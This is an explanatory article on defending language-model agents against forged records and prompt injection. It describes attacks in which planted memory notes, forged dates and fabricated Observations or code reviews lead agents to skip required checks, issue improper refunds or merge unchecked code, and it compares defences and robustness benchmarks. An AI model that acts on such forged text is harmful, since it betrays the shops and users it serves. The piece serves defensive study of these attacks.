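Some agents keep notes of past decisions in a database and consult them in later sessions. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted notes that recorded required checks as already done, then added more notes that cited the first ones as precedent. In simulated tests of 50 trials each, a health-records agent skipped its checks every time on all three models tried. The attack succeeded in 52 percent of trials against a question-answering agent and 48 percent against a shopping agent, both of which had other evidence available. The attacker needs a way to write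 to the agent's memory, for instance through a compromised plugin or a database that several users share.

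## Which defences stop a forged record

WithSecure Labs assumes that attackers will eventually get an injection past the model, so it advises developers to limit what a deceived agent can do. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* similarly treats the agent's action, rather than the injection, as the breach.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. WithSecure Labs drew four general measures from it:

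- Give the model access only to the tools and data it needs.
- Have a person approve critical operations.
- Use a format such as OpenAI's ChatML, which marks who each message came from, to keep the user's text apart from everything else.
- Treat the model as untrusted and leave the final decision to software outside it.

Restricting access would not have helped the bookshop much, because an assistant that handles refunds needs a refund tool. Human approval depends on what the reviewer sees. A developer approving the merge would have needed the executor's own list of completed steps to catch the fabricated code review that coding agents accepted. That list would have shown that no tool had fetched the code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) adds that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

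### Tools that check the request

WithSecure Labs' most specific advice is about the tools. The order tool should take the user ID from the customer's login session, or at least compare the ID supplied by the model with the one in the session. The refund tool should independently check that the order is eligible and the amount is correct. WithSecure Labs reported no trials of these checks, but the shop's records are enough to work out what would have happened with them in place.

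| Attack | User ID comes from the login session | Refund tool looks up the order, date and price |
|---|---|---|
| Forged date | No effect, since the customer used his own ID | Stops it: the order is only seven days old |
| Forged order list | No effect, for the same reason | Stops it: the shop has already delivered the book |
| Repeated refund call | No effect, for the same reason | Stops it: the shop has already delivered the book |
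| Another customer's orders | Stops it: the tool returns the customer's own orders | No effect, since the attack asks for no refund |

These checks don't make the model harder to fool. The assistant would still call Refund User after reading the forged date, but the tool would reject the refund. The price needs its own check because a customer with an eligible order could forge only the price. A tool that checked eligibility but accepted the model's figure would then pay out thousands of dollars for a cheap book.

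Removing the user ID from the order tool's inputs is safer, because the model then can't supply the wrong one. Comparing the two IDs, however, can alert the shop to an attack when they don't match.

The same checks would protect the practice bank. A parameterised query would stop the attacker from injecting SQL through the user ID, but the tool would still accept a plain "2" and return another customer's transactions. Taking the ID from the session would stop both attacks.

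### What the checks leave open

A refund tool can protect the shop's money, but it doesn't stop the assistant from giving false answers. A customer with a forged date might still get written confirmation that the shop owes him a refund, even if the tool blocks the payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count embarrassing screenshots of this general kind among the main risks for a customer-service chatbot.

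Some decisions can't be checked against an independent record. The shop knows when a customer placed an order, but not whether the book arrived with torn pages. If its policy covered damaged books, the executor's list could expose a forged inspection, but it couldn't show whether the book was damaged.

Indirect injection is harder to stop because the agent is working for a legitimate user, so the session check passes. Suppose the bookshop assistant could read reviews, and a forged record in one of them made it refund an order the customer still wanted. The customer is logged in, the order is theirs and it may well be eligible, in which case neither tool's checks would block the refund. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to summarise product reviews and, after reading an attacker's text, adds an item to the shopping cart. The website correctly carries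 out a valid call that the user never asked for.

The executor's list is a partial defence against the fabricated code review. Software could block a merge until the list included a tool call that fetched the changes. The model would then have the real changes in its context, but the forged ones would be there too, and it might still rely on them.

### Prompt injection or insecure tool design?

A contributor to OWASP's project proposed a version of the refund attack as an example for its list, but was unsure where it belonged. The attack used prompt injection, but the agent also should not have been able to issue a refund that didn't match the shop's records. Someone replied, agreeing that it was both prompt injection and insecure plugin design ("plugin" is the list's word for a tool).

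OWASP's entry on plugins, *LLM07*, closely describes the bookshop's fault. One of its examples is a plugin that treats everything the model sends it as written by the user, and acts without further authorisation. The entry recommends type and range checks on inputs, minimal privileges, proper user authentication and manual approval for sensitive actions. A range check might have caught the $7000.99 refund, but catching a $6.99 refund for an order that was too recent requires checking the order itself.

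According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list ranks prompt injection first and "excessive agency" third, and no longer has a separate entry for plugin design. Excessive agency covers some of the same problems, such as tools that can do more than the agent's job requires.

Both diagnoses of the refund attack are right, but only one leads to a dependable fix, which is to add a database lookup to the refund tool. That is routine work, while nobody can guarantee that a language model will reject every forged date.

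### Structured tool calls and role tags

Most current agents use structured tool calls, whereas the bookshop's executor searched for calls in the model's ordinary text. The model writes each call in a dedicated format, and the provider's software passes it to the application separately from the reply. The application returns the result in a message with its own role tag and an identifier that links it to the call.

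This weakens the attack in which Capitella asked the model to repeat a refund call. If the model repeated the passage in its reply, the executor would treat it as text. The customer would have to persuade the model to make a genuine call, which is a more obvious request to break the rules. A format check alone wouldn't stop that call, since a refund of $10000.99 can be correctly formatted.

Structured calls protect less against forged Observations. They label the customer's message and the tool's result differently, which the bookshop's software probably did not do. But the model still has to act on the difference, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states that a model "has no way to verify provenance". The fabricated code review, for example, deceived three coding agents that all use structured calls.

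Developers can also strip role tags from anything a user or web page supplies. This is worth doing because typed thinking tags helped some attacks a lot, but forged reasoning has also succeeded without them. The bookshop forgeries contained no special tags, only the ordinary words "Thought" and "Observation" as labels. A filter can't delete those words without damaging legitimate messages, and an attacker could probably reword them anyway.

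### Asking the agent to reconsider

Nakash and colleagues tested three ways of making an agent reassess its plans before acting. Self-reflection instructs the agent, in its prompt, to reconsider safety after each thought. The hesitation reflector uses a separate model to look for signs of reluctance in the agent's thoughts. The safe reflector checks more broadly whether the agent should go ahead. The table gives average attack success across the four models and the false alarms on 1,000 harmless thoughts.

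| Defence | Ordinary injection | "Foot in the door" | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 81.8% | n/a |
| Self-reflection | 37.6% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Hesitation reflector | 34.3% | 69.8% | 0% |
| Safe reflector | 3.9% | 6.5% | 16% |

Only the safe reflector made a large difference, cutting attack success by 87 to 100 percent depending on the model and the attack. Self-reflection made two of the eight results slightly worse.

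The safe reflector has a false-alarm rate of 16 percent per thought. The bookshop's honest refund request involved three thoughts that followed a tool result, so if false alarms were independent, the reflector would interrupt about 41 percent of such requests. It also needs an extra model call for each check. Nakash and colleagues warn that people who receive too many alerts may stop reading them carefully.

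"Synthetic Recollections" didn't test the defences against injected thoughts, on the grounds that a harmful thought would trigger a response anyway. That is plausible when the thought is a plan to send someone's password to a stranger. But after reading a forged date, the bookshop assistant would think only that the order was old enough and the policy allowed a refund. A reflector checking this thought would have little to flag, since its only fault is a false fact. The reflector would need access to the real date to catch the error, and then the refund tool might as well check the date itself.

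### Restricting the agent's choices

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They instead propose restricting the agent so that untrusted text it has read can't trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs, three of which are directly relevant to the bookshop.

In the action-selector design, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the results, so a forged record in a review or a code description never reaches it. A customer can still type a forgery, but it can influence only which action the model selects. This is safe if any customer can safely start any of the actions, so "refund this order" would have to include its own eligibility check. The design makes the assistant considerably less useful. The assistant couldn't explain why it had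 refused a refund, because it wouldn't see the order or the policy, and the system would turn away reasonable requests that its developers hadn't foreseen.

Plan-then-execute is more flexible. The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside material, then carries them out. Text in a review can't add or remove a call. With the fabricated code review, the agent would have had to fetch the real changes if its plan included that step. Planted text can still affect the content of a planned call. In the paper's example, an assistant plans to read a calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss, and an injection in the calendar can rewrite the email's text but can't change who receives it. The design also poorly suits tasks where the agent needs to see the results of earlier steps before choosing later ones.

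Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that plan-then-execute doesn't protect against injections in the user's own message, which is where all four bookshop attacks were. The model would read the forged date check while planning, and might leave the real check out of the plan because it seemed already done.

Context minimisation is better suited to this problem. The model converts the customer's message into a limited request, such as "refund order 001", and the software then deletes the message. By the time the assistant considers eligibility, the forged Observation is gone and only the real tools can supply a date. This works only if the limited request has no field for a date or a price. Deleting the message also discards any useful details the customer wrote, unless the developer included a field for them in the request.

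### Programs written before the web page arrives

Piet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents that use websites. They argue that ReAct is the wrong default there, because the model chooses its next action immediately after reading text that strangers may have written. In their "compile-and-execute" design, a model first writes a complete program from the user's request and a description of what the website can do. Ordinary software then runs the program. Text from the site can supply values or determine which existing branch the program follows, but it can't create new actions. If a step needs language understanding, the program can call a second model that has no tools and returns only a value of a specified type.

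Six annotators examined the 860 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents, and judged that a fixed program could handle 81 percent of them without a language model at run time. The other 19 percent needed a model to interpret content, and none required the agent to make a new plan midway.

These are judgements about feasibility, as nobody ran an agent on the tasks. They also assume that every website offers a complete and trustworthy programming interface, which is far from true. The existing interface of WebArena's discussion forum supports only 33 percent of the forum's 129 tasks. Building the missing interfaces is also risky, because a model that helps write one may read live pages containing an attacker's instructions.

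Even with a perfect interface, the design would prevent only some of the harm from a forged record. If the program always fetches the code before merging, a forged record can't make it skip that step. But if the program asks a model whether the changes are valid, planted text may still trick the model into answering yes, and Piet and colleagues list a nearly identical case as a remaining weakness. They also assume the user is honest, so they don't address a customer who forges his own order history.

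### How well current models resist injection

Models have become much better at resisting ordinary indirect injection. TechFeed describes a benchmark of 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of graphical interfaces, which Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on a single attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, down from 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate test of browser agents across 129 scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

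OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent for robustness against direct injection and 97.13 percent against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Companies use different tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

The setting and the number of attempts can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

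None of these figures separates forged thoughts or tool results from planted instructions, so developers can't use them to estimate how often a forged record would work on the newest models. The success rates could differ greatly. In Choi and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.2, forged data worked about half the time, while ordinary injections almost never worked.
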